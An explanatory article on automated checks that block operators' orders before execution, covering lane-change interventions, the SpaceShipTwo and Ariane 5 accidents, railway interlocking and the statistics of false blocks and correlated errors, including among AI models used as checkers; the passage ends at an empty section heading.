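# Automated checks that can block a human order before it is carried out

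## What it means for a machine to block a human order

Many machines check a person's order before carrying it out, and withhold the action, temporarily or permanently, if the order fails the check. A railway signalling system checks that a route is free before it clears the signal, and a hospital's prescribing software compares a dose with the patient's record before it sends the prescription to the pharmacy. The mechanical checks that railway engineers built in the nineteenth century tested simple facts, such as the position of a lever. Many newer checks infer from sensors and records whether an action is safe, and they can be wrong.

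*Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) describes a driver who is about to change lanes and has not noticed a faster car coming up from behind. The order begins before the driver's hands move, with more frequent glances at the side mirror. Then the driver turns the wheel, the steering gear turns the front tyres, and the car crosses the line. A moment later, it fills the space that the faster car needs.

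A machine has different options at each point along this path. While the driver is only glancing at the mirror, the machine can only predict an order. Once the driver has turned the steering wheel, but before the tyres respond, it can pass the order on, resist it or disregard it. After the car has crossed the line, it can only try to undo what has happened by braking or steering back. In a car whose steering column joins the wheel to the axle, a motor can push against the driver's hands, but a car can disregard the steering movement altogether only if a computer relays it.

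Lane-change checks exist outside the laboratory. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, added "blind spot intervention" to its new-car rating programme in its *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024). Transport Topics' *Four New Technologies Added for 2026 Crash Safety Ratings* says the function intervenes when a driver tries to move toward a vehicle in the blind spot.

### The terms

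An order is any act by which a person tells a machine to do something, such as turning a wheel, moving a stick, typing a dose or pressing a key. The **operator** is the person who gives the order, such as the driver in the lane change, or a pilot, prescriber, trader, signaller or commander in other settings.

A **pre-execution check** automatically tests an order after a person gives it and before it takes effect. In the example, the car compares the driver's steering movement with the position and speed of the vehicle behind. A **block** occurs when the check stops the order from taking effect, temporarily or permanently. Here, the driver turns the wheel but the car stays in its lane.

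Blocks can be hard or soft. A **hard block** is one that the operator who gave the order cannot lift alone. In Inagaki and Sheridan's version, which they call hard protection, the car does not respond to the driver's steering for a while, whatever the driver does. A limit on a trader's orders is also a hard block if the trader needs a risk manager to raise it. A **soft block** is one that the operator can override with a further action, such as a confirmation or extra force. In the car, the steering wheel becomes slightly stiffer than usual, but a driver who pushes harder can still change lanes.

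A check can make two kinds of mistakes. A **false block** stops an order that was right, as when a car's radar mistakes a roadside barrier for a vehicle and keeps the driver from moving into an empty lane. A **missed order** is a dangerous or improper order that the check lets through, as when dirt covers the sensor and the driver can steer into the path of a faster car. Designers can use the sensors' error rates to calculate how often to expect each mistake. An **override** is any way a blocked order can still take effect, such as extra force on the wheel, a supervisor's key or a switch that turns the check off.

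### Acting for a person and stopping a person

Inagaki and Sheridan classify a driver's actions by whether they are necessary, permissible or inappropriate at a given moment, and by whether the computer detects the driver performing them. The driver needs help in two of the six combinations.

Suppose that the car ahead brakes sharply and a distracted driver does not touch the pedal. If the computer detects that the driver has not taken a necessary action and the car brakes by itself, it acts for the driver. If the driver instead starts a lane change that the computer detects is inappropriate, and the car holds the steering, it stops the driver. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*, calls the driver's behaviour omission-like in the braking case and commission-like in the lane change. Only the car that holds the steering blocks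 an order, because the distracted driver gave none.

The two machines also work in opposite sequence. In automatic braking, the computer first looks for danger ahead and, if it finds some, checks whether the driver is already braking. A lane-change check waits until it detects an order from the driver, or signs of one, and only then examines the traffic.

This difference affects how the machines fail. A car can detect whether its driver is braking because its electronics already register the pedal. It is harder to tell whether the driver means to change lanes, because the computer has to infer this early, from behaviour such as mirror glances. The check can therefore be wrong about whether there is an order, as well as whether the order is safe. Waiting until the driver's hands move would make the order clearer but leave less time to respond.

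Mistakes also have different results. A car that brakes for a danger that does not exist does something nobody ordered, and the car behind may run into it. When a lane-change check wrongly imposes a hard block, the driver's order is not carried out and, as Inagaki and Sheridan put it, the driver loses the chance of a proper lane change. That loss is small on an empty road, but a driver trying to swerve round an obstacle could hit it.

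People also seem to react differently to the two machines. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai compared them in driving-simulator experiments in 2007 and 2008, which Inagaki and Sheridan summarise. Drivers accepted automatic braking well but did not fully accept the hard block on lane changes, even though warnings did too little to prevent collisions when drivers disregarded them. The experimenters assumed that the computer never misjudged the traffic or the driver, so false blocks cannot explain the reluctance. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but may be reluctant to accept one that prohibits what they want to do. The experiments cannot confirm this, because the two tasks also differ in other ways, such as how easily a driver can see the danger without help.

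According to Inagaki, Japanese pre-crash systems of around 2011 tightened the seat belt, gave a warning and then braked if the driver was late. Manufacturers built them to reduce the damage of a collision rather than avoid it altogether, because the authorities feared that drivers who could count on full protection would stop watching the road. Blocking a driver's orders could also make the driver less attentive, since someone who expects the car to refuse every bad lane change has less reason to look in the mirror.

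Some cases are close to the border between blocking an order and helping to carry it out. In 1995 a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, after its pilots responded to a ground-proximity alert with maximum thrust but did not retract the speed brakes they had extended earlier to descend. Inagaki (2003) argues in *Adaptive Automation* that a mechanism to retract the brakes automatically could have prevented the crash. Such a mechanism would cancel a setting the pilots had chosen, but it would also supply a step they had left out. It would not be a block, because it would serve their latest intention, which was to climb, whereas a block obstructs what the operator is trying to do now.

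### Warnings, vetoes and emergency stops

A warning does not stop an order. If the driver hears the alarm and keeps turning the wheel, the car changes lanes, so the driver has the final say. Under a soft block, the car stays in its lane if the driver keeps turning with the same force, and the driver has to do something more to change lanes. Designers can easily confuse a warning with a soft block, and the practical test is what happens if the operator carries on. People do not always heed warnings, and they need time to interpret them. Inagaki and Sheridan give these two known weaknesses as reasons for considering anything stronger.

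A block can also be less intrusive than a warning. If the computer wrongly infers that a driver wants to change lanes, a warning alarm annoys the driver. A silent block may go unnoticed, because the driver would feel resistance only when turning the wheel and doesn't intend to turn it.

The veto needs more explanation because, in the usual account of automation, the person holds it. That account goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their manipulators. The account ranks systems by how much the computer does. Inagaki reproduces a simplified version with ten levels, as follows.

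| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing and acting |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Accepting it or not, and acting |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion after approval | Approving |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion after a set time | A veto within that time |
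| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Learning of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, then informs the person on request | Asking afterwards |
| 9 | Acts, then informs the person if its program so decides | Perhaps learning of it afterwards |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | Nothing |

At level 6 the machine proposes an action and the person can refuse it. A block reverses these roles, and the scale has no natural place for it. A car with a hard block on lane changes suggests no options to the driver and starts no manoeuvre of its own, so it is at level 1 for choosing and steering. Yet when the car refuses a lane change, its driver has less say than the person at level 6. A designer who describes such a car only by its level will leave out the block, which is its most important feature.

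If the person at level 6 is distracted and lets the time run out, the machine acts. If an operator does not respond to a block, however, the order is not carried out, which is safe when the order was wrong but may be dangerous when it was right.

FAA's *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors standard, contains the same ten levels, listed from high to low. A separate clause covers the reverse arrangement, advising that automation "should not be able to veto user actions" in a way that leaves the user no means of override, unless the user has too little time to decide. In the terms used here, the clause advises against hard blocks except in emergencies. The lane change could fall under the exception, because the faster car may be seconds away. Engineers and regulators still dispute who should have final authority in such cases.

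A block prevents an action from starting, whereas an emergency stop interrupts one already under way. Many factory machines have both. An interlocked guard blocks a press from starting while the guard is open, even if the worker pushes the start button. The red button halts a press that is already moving, so someone has to deal with a half-formed workpiece or an injured hand. The distinction is harder to draw on the road, where the driver's steering takes effect continuously. A car that resists the first movement of the wheel blocks the lane change, and one that steers back after crossing the line interrupts it.

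### Where such checks are in use

Railway interlocking prevents a signaller from clearing a signal for a route that conflicts with one already set. The flight-control computers of some airliners limit how steeply a pilot can pitch the aircraft up, however far the pilot pulls the stick. Hospital prescribing software checks for allergies, drug interactions and excessive doses, and may refuse to send the prescription. Brokers' systems reject orders that exceed price or size limits before they reach the exchange. Ignition interlocks in some cars prevent the engine from starting if the driver's breath contains too much alcohol. Electronic locks on some nuclear warheads prevent arming until the crew enters a code from higher authority.

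The ignition interlock tests the driver, the warhead lock tests for a code, and the lane-change check tests the traffic. A designer must therefore first decide what to check, and a check can work perfectly and still test the wrong thing. A lane-change check that measures only the distance to the car behind and ignores its speed will allow the order in the example.

The designer must also decide how firmly to block. If the system only makes the steering wheel stiffer, a driver who has seen something the sensors missed can still turn it, but so can a driver who is wrong. Inagaki reports that drivers sometimes prefer this soft protection, although it may not prevent every error. The guidelines of Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project, which industry, universities and government have run together since 1991, also state that drivers should be able to override a system while it is acting.

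Designers also have to decide what the system shows the person it blocks. A driver who feels the wheel stiffen and sees no reason for it may mistake the block for a steering fault and steer against it. This is an example of what researchers call automation surprise.

The last question is who is responsible for the result. Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that it is wise to blame someone for an accident merely because they held all the authority, if they had no time to use it. A hard block can produce the opposite case, in which a driver has time to act and rightly decides to turn, but the block prevents it.

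## Choosing which orders to check and what evidence to use

An order can be wrong because the person had no authority to give it, or because the action would do harm. A **procedural check** tests whether the right person gave the order in the right way, for example by requiring a password, a key or a second signature. A **substantive check** tests whether the ordered action is safe or sensible in the situation. An order can pass one of these checks and fail the other.

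### The right person and the wrong action

On 31 October 2014, two test pilots took SpaceShipTwo on its fourth rocket-powered flight. Scaled Composites, a Californian aircraft company, was developing the craft to carry Virgin Galactic's passengers on short trips to space. The craft's twin tail booms could pivot upward by 60 degrees to slow and steady it as it fell back into the atmosphere. Locks held this mechanism, called the feather, down until the co-pilot released them with a handle.

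*In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight* (2015), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, gives the planned unlocking speed as Mach 1.4, or 1.4 times the speed of sound. The co-pilot unlocked the feather at about Mach 0.82, roughly 15 seconds early. Just below the speed of sound, the air lifts the tail, and the actuators that moved the feather were too weak to hold it down without the locks. The feather opened although neither pilot had touched the separate handle that deploys it. The craft began to break up less than three seconds after the locks released. The co-pilot died and the pilot was seriously injured.

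The co-pilot's order would have passed a procedural check. Unlocking the feather was his task, and he did not have to wait for the pilot's instruction. He moved the handle as its designers intended, to the right around a stop and then down. Only a substantive check, such as one that measured the speed, could have stopped him.

The opposite case is common in hospitals. A nurse who isn't authorized to prescribe may enter the correct drug and dose for a patient who needs it. A check of the dose finds nothing wrong, but the software blocks the order because of who entered it. Some machines need both kinds of check. On nuclear weapons, for example, a code lock can test authority while separate devices test for physical conditions such as the acceleration of a launch.

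Procedural checks are often easier to build, because the machine only has to compare a credential with a list. But people may then treat a completed procedure as proof that the action is right. Similarly, Carrone (2016), in *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*, reports that investigators of the loss of the European rocket Ariane 5 wanted software reviewers to examine the substance of an argument, not merely confirm that somebody had carried out the verification.

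### Kinds of test, from the easiest to the hardest

The simplest substantive test compares an order with a fixed limit, such as the largest dose of a drug that any adult should receive. It needs no information about the situation, so a faulty sensor cannot affect it. It catches large errors, such as an extra zero. Because Citigroup had no such limit on order size, part of a trader's mistaken order reached the market. The test does not catch a wrong order of ordinary size, such as a normal dose for the wrong patient. A limit on the order itself would not have worked on SpaceShipTwo, because the handle has only two positions and the order therefore has no size to limit.

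A test of sequence catches steps that the operator has left out or reversed. On SpaceShipTwo, the pilots could not deploy the feather until they had unlocked it, but this did not help when the air opened the feather without a command from the pilots. The flight plan also required the pilot to adjust the tail before the co-pilot unlocked the feather. A check that enforced this sequence would have blocked the co-pilot's order, but only briefly. In simulator tests after the accident, the tail adjustment came less than two seconds after 0.8 Mach, and the craft needed another 13 or 14 seconds to reach 1.4 Mach, so a co-pilot who unlocked the feather straight after the adjustment would have followed the sequence and still been far too early.

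A test of a physical condition would have worked better. If a device had kept the feather locked until the craft reached 1.4 Mach, the feather would have stayed down. Such a test depends on its sensors, and SpaceShipTwo had two systems for measuring speed, one relative to the air and the other relative to the earth. When the display switched between them shortly before the accident, the reading dropped from 0.795 to 0.705 Mach because the craft was flying into a headwind. A difference of that size would not have defeated the check, because the upward force on the tail ends at about 1.0 Mach, well below 1.4.

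The designer must also choose what to measure and when. The risk to the feather depends on the force on the tail, and speed is only a guide to that force. On the second powered flight, in 2013, the crew unlocked the feather at 1.31 Mach, above the 1.2 Mach planned for that flight. Later the craft slowed through the speed of sound in a test that deliberately took it near its limits. The air lifted the tail again, and the feather moved by about 0.8 degrees for less than a second. A speed check when the crew unlocked the feather would have allowed the order and given no protection afterwards.

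Comparing an order with normal practice can catch one that breaks no written limit, such as a prescription for a drug that the doctor has never given to similar patients. The check needs a good record of what is normal. SpaceShipTwo's crews had unlocked the feather on only two earlier powered flights, at 1.31 and 1.36 Mach, and the planned speed rose from one flight to the next. An order to unlock it at 0.82 Mach would still have stood out, but with so short a record, so would a proper order on a new kind of flight, and the check would wrongly block it. Even with a long record, the check will treat a dangerous shortcut as normal if operators take it regularly.

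A second person can notice errors that no designer foresaw, if they have the time and information to judge the order. The co-pilot said "unlocking" as he began to move the handle, and the locks released 1.1 seconds later. The pilot, who was busy flying, told investigators he had not known the feather was unlocked early. Scaled's engineers and pilots said the workload at this stage was too high for him to cross-check the speed. The NTSB suggested a procedure in which one pilot calls for the action and the other responds, so that both take part in the decision. Virgin Galactic later said it was adopting such a procedure for all safety-critical crew actions. Even with this procedure, two people who share a mistaken belief will both approve the order.

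The hardest test is to infer what the operator intended. It might catch a slip that breaks no rule, as when a trader sells a share he meant to buy. But an operator can intend both a specific action and a wider plan that the action violates. The co-pilot plainly meant to unlock the feather, since he announced it and the handle took some force to move. He presumably also meant to follow the flight plan. A computer that checked only whether he meant to unlock the feather would have allowed the order, while one that checked whether the order fit his intention to follow the flight plan would have blocked it.

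It is also hard to find out what someone was thinking. The investigators had a video of the cockpit, 662 channels of flight data and nine months to study them, whereas an automated check would have had about a second. They considered whether the co-pilot had mistaken the acceleration reading for his speed, since the two were displayed near each other in the same size and colour, and the acceleration reading passed through 1.4 just before he announced the unlocking. They judged this unlikely. Their best explanation was that time pressure had contributed to his recalling the steps in the wrong order, and that the unfamiliar vibration and acceleration had added to his workload.

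### Corroboration and common cause

**Corroboration** is evidence, from a source other than the order, that the order fits the situation. A speed reading can corroborate an order to unlock the feather, and a record of the patient's allergies can corroborate a prescription.

The value of evidence depends on how independent it is of the order. A confirmation box adds little, because the answer comes from the person who gave the order and who probably still believes it is right. The same problem can be harder to notice when a check relies on data that person entered. If a doctor types a child's weight as 40 kilograms instead of 14, and the software uses that figure to calculate the largest safe dose, the check will approve an overdose because the mistake has raised the limit. A weight taken directly from the ward's scales would expose the error.

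When a check uses several pieces of evidence, they must also be independent of one another. On SpaceShipTwo, both pilots' speed displays had just switched to the inertial navigation system, so an error in that system could have misled both pilots even if each read a different display. A **common cause** is one fault that makes several supposedly separate sources of evidence misleading at once. Carrone similarly defines a common cause failure for machinery as the concurrent failure of two or more separate channels, which causes the whole system to fail.

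The standard example is the first flight of Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996. The rocket carried two inertial reference systems to measure its position and movement, one active and one backup, with identical hardware and software. The software, which engineers had reused from Ariane 4, tried to convert a number into a 16-bit format that can hold nothing above 32,767. The number was too large, so the backup shut down, and the active unit shut down 72 milliseconds later for the same reason. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket broke up about 39 seconds into the flight.

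The backup would have protected the rocket against a broken component in the active unit, but not against a mistake in the program that both units ran. Carrone therefore considers non-identical components less vulnerable to failures with a common cause. However, sources that work differently also disagree more often, as SpaceShipTwo's two speed systems did, and the designer must decide which to trust. Voting does not always settle this, because two faulty sensors have outvoted a correct one in flight. To calculate how much a second source adds, a designer must estimate how often both will fail together.

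### How railway interlocking works

Railway interlocking uses simple tests and strong corroboration. It grew out of an effort to save labour. According to *Principles of Interlocking*, a signalman who had to walk to each of the scattered points and signals could work only a few, so railways gathered the levers in one place. Points are the movable rails that guide a train onto one track or another. With the point and signal levers side by side, engineers could connect them mechanically.

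*Railway Signalling Principles* (Pachl, 2021) sets out the conditions for a safe route. All points on the route must be in the right position and locked, and must stay locked while a train has authority to cross them. Conflicting movements must be impossible. Vehicles on adjoining tracks must be unable to stray into the train's path, and the track ahead must be clear.

Pachl's example is a small junction where a single line leaves a double line. It has five sets of points and twelve possible routes. For each route, a table lists the position of the points and the other routes the signaller may not set at the same time.

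| Route | Points in normal position | Points in reverse position |
|---|---|---|
| 11-B1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | none |
| 21-B1 | 3, 4 | 1, 2 |
| 12-A1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | none |

Routes 11-B1 and 21-B1 exclude each other automatically because they need points 1 and 2 in different positions. Routes 11-B1 and 12-A1 need the same points in the same positions, so the points cannot prevent both routes from being set at once. This can happen, for example, when trains would use one track in opposite directions. The interlocking then needs an additional lock between the two signals. In total, route 11-B1 excludes seven of the other eleven routes.

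In a mechanical signal box, the lever frame enforces these rules. Each lever drives a notched metal blade, and metal pieces can slide sideways between the blades. If any of the points for route 11-B1 are in the wrong position, a sliding piece has no notch to enter, and the lever for that route's signal will not move. When all the points are right, the signaller can pull the lever, and its blade pushes the pieces into notches in the blades of the conflicting levers. This locks the lever for route 12-A1 until the signaller returns the first signal to stop. *Mechanical locking* explains that the mechanism prevents even the first movement of a locked lever, so a conflicting signal never begins to clear.

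The frame registers only lever positions, which show what the signaller has ordered but not what has happened on the track. A signaller who had forgotten a stationary train could therefore clear a signal and send another train into it.

The track circuit supplied independent evidence of whether a section of track was occupied. William Robinson invented it in 1872, and Railway Signaling and Communications (1958), a trade journal, records its first use in automatic signalling that same year, on the Philadelphia & Erie railroad. A battery feeds a current into the two rails at one end of a section, and the current holds a relay (an electrical switch) up at the other end. When a train enters the section, its wheels and axles connect the rails and divert the current, so the relay drops and registers the section as occupied. The relay also drops if the battery dies or a wire breaks, so the signal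 stays at stop.

In the 1920s, engineers began to develop interlockings that used relay circuits instead of sliding metal. Software interlockings followed from the 1980s. Some programs apply the route table directly. Others represent each set of points and each signal as a separate element and search for a route between them. The search starts at the entrance signal and splits wherever the points offer a choice. When one branch reaches the destination, a response returns along it and the program deletes the other branches. Conflicting routes lock each other out because their searches overlap.

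The protection continues after the signal clears. Trains' *Train signals* describes how engineers found ways to keep a route from changing once it had been assigned to a train. In many modern installations, the points become free section by section after the train passes. If the signaller cancels a route while a train is approaching, many systems wait before releasing the points so that the train has time to stop. The unlocking on SpaceShipTwo's second powered flight lacked this continuing protection.

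Interlocking is dependable partly because it deals with few states. Five sets of points with two positions each have only 32 combinations, and a section of track is either clear or occupied. The rules are also fixed, because the track layout determines which routes conflict. Most importantly, a train can wait safely at a stop signal when evidence is missing. Carrone calls this design philosophy "de-energize-to-trip", in which a loss of power or a broken circuit puts the system into its safe state.

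Pachl warns that a track circuit can still show an occupied section as clear if heavy rust or dirt on the rails keeps the wheels from making electrical contact. Some maintenance vehicles go undetected even on clean rails. To keep the rails clean, many railways require a minimum number of trains, typically one a day. If none has run, the driver of the next train must proceed slowly enough to stop for anything in sight. A second track circuit on the same rails would not help, because the rust could make both fail. An axle counter would be better corroboration, since it compares the number of axles entering and leaving a section and does not need current to flow through the wheels.

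Interlocking also allows some wrong orders, because it checks only that the route is safe. For example, a signaller can send a train to the wrong platform if the route there is clear and properly locked.

### Why nothing stopped the co-pilot

An equally simple check was possible on SpaceShipTwo. The feather's lock handle had two positions, the rule for unlocking it specified one speed, and the onboard computers already measured the spacecraft's speed. The computers displayed a caution if the feather was still locked at 1.5 Mach, but the designers had provided no barrier against unlocking it too early.

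The omission began in the company's hazard analysis. Scaled had recognised that the feather would probably destroy the craft if it opened during the climb, but its analysts assumed that the pilots would always release the locks at the right time because they had trained for it. On that assumption, the feather could open only if the left and right actuation systems both failed, and the analysts put the probability of that below one in a million. In the accident, a single early movement of the handle released the locks, and the air then overpowered both actuators even though they were working as designed.

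US regulations required the analysis to cover human error. The FAA, which issued the permit for the flights, found that the analysis did not cover it adequately and waived the requirement. The NTSB identified the probable cause as Scaled's failure to consider and protect against a single human error with catastrophic results. PBS quoted NTSB board member Robert Sumwalt as saying the company had "put all their eggs in the basket of the pilots doing it correctly."

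The co-pilot's record shows why good performance in training is weak evidence here. He had taken part in 112 simulator runs in the eleven weeks before the flight, and nobody reported him unlocking the feather early. But a pilot who makes this mistake once in 100 attempts has about a one-in-three chance of completing 112 attempts without it. The simulator also lacked the vibration and acceleration of a real flight. It did not model the feather opening by itself, so a pilot who unlocked too early would not have seen the consequence.

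### Which orders to block

These cases suggest that a designer should consider a block when a wrong order would do large and irreversible harm, the available evidence can show that the order is wrong, and waiting is safe. A signaller's order to clear a conflicting signal meets all three conditions. A doctor's choice between two reasonable drugs usually fails the second, because nothing in the patient's record shows which is right, and a block would replace one judgement with another.

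The rule leaves out how often operators make the mistake. Even a rare error is worth blocking if it would be catastrophic and delaying the order would do almost no harm. Frequency matters more when wrongly blocking an order does harm.

The order to unlock the feather at 0.82 Mach also meets the conditions. The craft could not survive unlocking at that speed, the speed reading showed that the order was wrong, and the co-pilot could have waited another 15 seconds without harm. But if the feather was still locked at 1.8 Mach, the crew had to shut down the rocket motor and glide home. Beyond that speed, the craft would climb so high that returning with the feather down would expose it to dangerous heat and loads.

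Suppose the motor has burned past 1.8 Mach and the co-pilot tries to unlock the feather before re-entry, but a faulty sensor gives a low speed and the check blocks the order. The craft cannot wait, because it is already on a path back into the atmosphere. The order is the same as before, and a mistaken release could still be catastrophic at some speeds, but blocking it no longer leads to a safe state. Under the rule, then, the check should not block it. The rule has to take into account the conditions in which someone gives an order as well as the order itself, so a block on the feather should operate only while the crew can still abandon the climb.

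Virgin Galactic's later design reflects this difference from the railway. The company added an electromechanical device to SpaceShipTwo that stops pilots from inadvertently moving the feather locks during critical phases of flight. If the device fails, it leaves the handle free, whereas a failed track circuit holds a train at a signal. The crew can also override the device through separate electrical and mechanical controls. However, if the device fails unnoticed, the crew has no more protection than the co-pilot had in 2014.

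Sometimes a designer can avoid the problem by moving the order to a different time. On SpaceShipOne, the earlier craft, pilots unlocked the feather immediately before they deployed it for re-entry, well away from the dangerous part of the climb. Scaled moved the step into the climb on SpaceShipTwo so that the crew would discover a jammed lock while they could still turn back. But the change also allowed the crew to unlock the feather at a speed that would destroy the craft.

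## Calculating how often the check will be wrong

Before anyone builds a check, a designer can estimate how often it will be wrong. The estimate depends on the check's error rates and on the share of orders that are dangerous, which is easy to forget but often matters more.

### The probability of stopping a bad order

Inagaki and Sheridan provide a probability model for the lane-change check. The computer has to detect that the driver is starting to change lanes, and it has to recognise that the traffic makes this dangerous. If it does both, a hard block prevents the accident:

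P(hard block prevents accident) = P(action detected) × P(danger recognised)

A warning or a soft block works only if the driver then gives up the lane change, which adds a third factor:

P(warning or soft block prevents accident) = P(action detected) × P(danger recognised) × P(driver desists)

A driver may be more likely to desist after a soft block than after a warning, because a stiff steering wheel is harder to ignore than a sound. A hard block always prevents at least as many accidents as either of these, because the chance that the driver desists is at most 1.

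When the lane change is safe, the computer intervenes wrongly if it detects the action and misjudges the traffic:

P(wrong intervention) = P(action detected) × P(safe traffic judged dangerous)

This probability is the same for a warning, a soft block and a hard block, because the computer makes the same judgement before each. The consequences of a wrong judgement are worst for the hard block, which the driver cannot override, but Inagaki and Sheridan do not quantify them.

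They also expect wrong interventions to be hard to reduce. Engineers tend to accept more false alarms to miss fewer dangers, and no single threshold suits drivers who differ in skill and in how they judge risk.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the two detections fail independently, as Inagaki and Sheridan assume. That is, a computer that has misread the driver must be no more likely than usual to misread the traffic. Suppose the computer wrongly detects a lane change 1% of the time and danger 1% of the time. Independent errors would coincide once in 10,000 times, which a designer might ignore. But a processor fault that causes both errors could make them coincide far more often.

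### Why most blocks can be false

The figures in this example are invented, and the calculations come from no published source. Hospital prescribing software receives 10,000 orders, one of which is dangerous. Doctors type their orders, so the software always detects them and the first probability in the model is 1. The check catches 99% of dangerous orders and wrongly stops 0.5% of good ones.

On average, the check blocks 0.99 dangerous orders and 9,999 × 0.005, or about 50, good ones. It therefore makes about 50 false blocks for each true one, and the probability that a blocked order is dangerous is

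0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 50) = about 1.9%.

This happens even though the check judges at least 99% of each kind of order correctly, because good orders outnumber dangerous ones by 9,999 to one. A small error rate among the good orders therefore produces many more blocks than a high success rate among the dangerous ones. The share of orders that are dangerous before any check is called the base rate.

Carli, Fahrni and colleagues (2018), in *Quality of Decision Support in Computerized Provider Order Entry*, reviewed 17 studies of hospital drug alerts and found that typically 20% to 40% of the alerts were right. One alert, for a harmful reaction to the blood thinner heparin, caught 87% of the patients who had the reaction and did not fire for 87% of those who didn't, yet it was right only 2.3% of the time. These figures imply that about one patient in 285 had the reaction.

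The base rate of a particular mistake is hard to measure because such mistakes often leave no record. In *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) searched the records of a large American health system for orders that a clinician had cancelled and soon entered again for a different patient. They found 11,537 among 21,401,986 orders in 2018, or about 5.4 per 10,000. This count misses mistakes that nobody noticed and includes some cancellations that were not mistakes. It also measures how often clinicians make the error rather than how often it does harm, because they had corrected these orders themselves.

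A check that wrongly stopped 0.5% of that system's orders would have made about 107,000 false blocks in the year, or nearly 300 a day. If it caught 99% of the wrong-patient orders, about 10% of its blocks would have been correct. The base rate also varies within a hospital, so a designer who measures a check's performance in one department cannot assume it will be the same in another. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* (Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate of up to 2 wrong-patient orders per 1,000 in emergency departments. At that rate, about 28% of the same check's blocks would be correct.

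### Requiring a second check to agree

The software can avoid most false blocks by blocking an order only if a second check, using different evidence, also finds it dangerous. Suppose the second check is cruder than the first, catching 95% of dangerous orders and wrongly stopping 5% of good ones. If the two checks fail independently, the probability that both wrongly stop a good order is 0.005 × 0.05, or 0.00025. False blocks fall from about 50 to about 2.5 per 10,000 orders, and the share of blocks that are right rises from 1.9% to about 27%.

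Using odds makes it easier to see why such a crude check helps so much. Before any check, the odds that an order is dangerous are 1 to 9,999. A block by the first check multiplies them by 0.99 ÷ 0.005, or 198, because a dangerous order is 198 times as likely as a good one to be blocked. Agreement from the second check multiplies them again by 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19. The odds are then about 0.38 to 1, or a probability of 27%.

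However, both checks must now recognise a dangerous order to block it, which happens with probability 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94%. The share of dangerous orders missed therefore rises from 1% to about 6%.

A designer who is more concerned about missing dangerous orders than about false blocks could let either check block an order on its own. Only 0.05% of dangerous orders would then get past both checks, but about 547 of every 10,000 orders would be falsely blocked. Requiring both checks to agree before blocking an order would reduce false blocks but let more dangerous orders through.

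If both checks read the same patient record, and an error in the record trips both on 0.1% of good orders, that adds about 10 false blocks, for a total of about 12.5. The share of blocks that are correct then falls from 27% to about 7%.

| Design | Dangerous orders missed | False blocks per 10,000 orders | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 1% | 50 | 1.9% |
| Either check can block | 0.05% | 547 | 0.2% |
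| Both must agree, independent | 6% | 2.5 | 27% |
| Both must agree, with a shared fault | 6% | 12.5 | 7% |

The shared fault is hard to notice by testing each check separately, because it raises the first check's rate of false blocks only from 0.5% to 0.6% and the second's from 5% to 5.1%. But it makes both checks wrongly block the same order five times as often, because they rarely did so by chance.

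A common cause can also make both checks miss the same dangerous orders. This does little harm if both checks must agree to block an order, because an order that either one misses already gets through. It matters much more if either check can block an order alone. In the worst case, the second check misses every order that the first misses, and missed orders rise twentyfold, from 0.05% to 1%.

### How independent two checks really are

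In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the common assumption that two checks will fail independently if different people build them. They used 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and every program had to pass 200 test cases before it entered the experiment.

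Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on one million further cases. Six programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But sometimes as many as eight failed on the same case. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post on the experiment and a later replication, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 127 times if the programs had failed independently, but this actually happened 1,255 times.

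One reason is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and people working separately tend to make mistakes in the same places. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. The shared specification may also have contributed. According to *Shape of Code*, people often raise this possibility, but no published study of it appears to exist.

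The replication used AI coding agents from five vendors instead of students. Shape of Code reports that their Python programs failed together on 424 inputs, compared with the 57 expected if the failures had been independent. The Pascal programs failed together on 426 inputs and the Rust programs on 424, compared with an expected 6 for each language.

AI models that judge other work also often make the same mistakes as one another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two models that choose among fixed answers with three language models from other companies. All five graded material that people had already graded, such as student essays and chatbot replies. Where the first fixed-answer model was most confident but wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent.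 For the second, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them. The study used grading and multiple-choice tasks, so the rates may not carry over to checks on orders. But a designer who wants one AI model to confirm another's judgement needs to measure how often they are both wrong on the same order. In the odds calculation, a second model that almost always repeats the first one's false blocks multiplies the odds by little more than 1, however accurate it is on its own.

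In the hospital example, a designer could run both checks on 10,000 past orders that turned out to be good and count how many both would have stopped. A count of about 12, instead of 2 or 3, would reveal the shared fault. Finding out whether the checks miss dangerous orders together is much harder, because if one order in 10,000 is dangerous, it takes about a million orders to collect 100 dangerous ones. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence at the failure rates that life-critical software must meet. A designer of such a system has to look directly for shared sensors, records and specifications, and should treat the multiplied figure as the best case.

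### When a hard block costs less than a soft one

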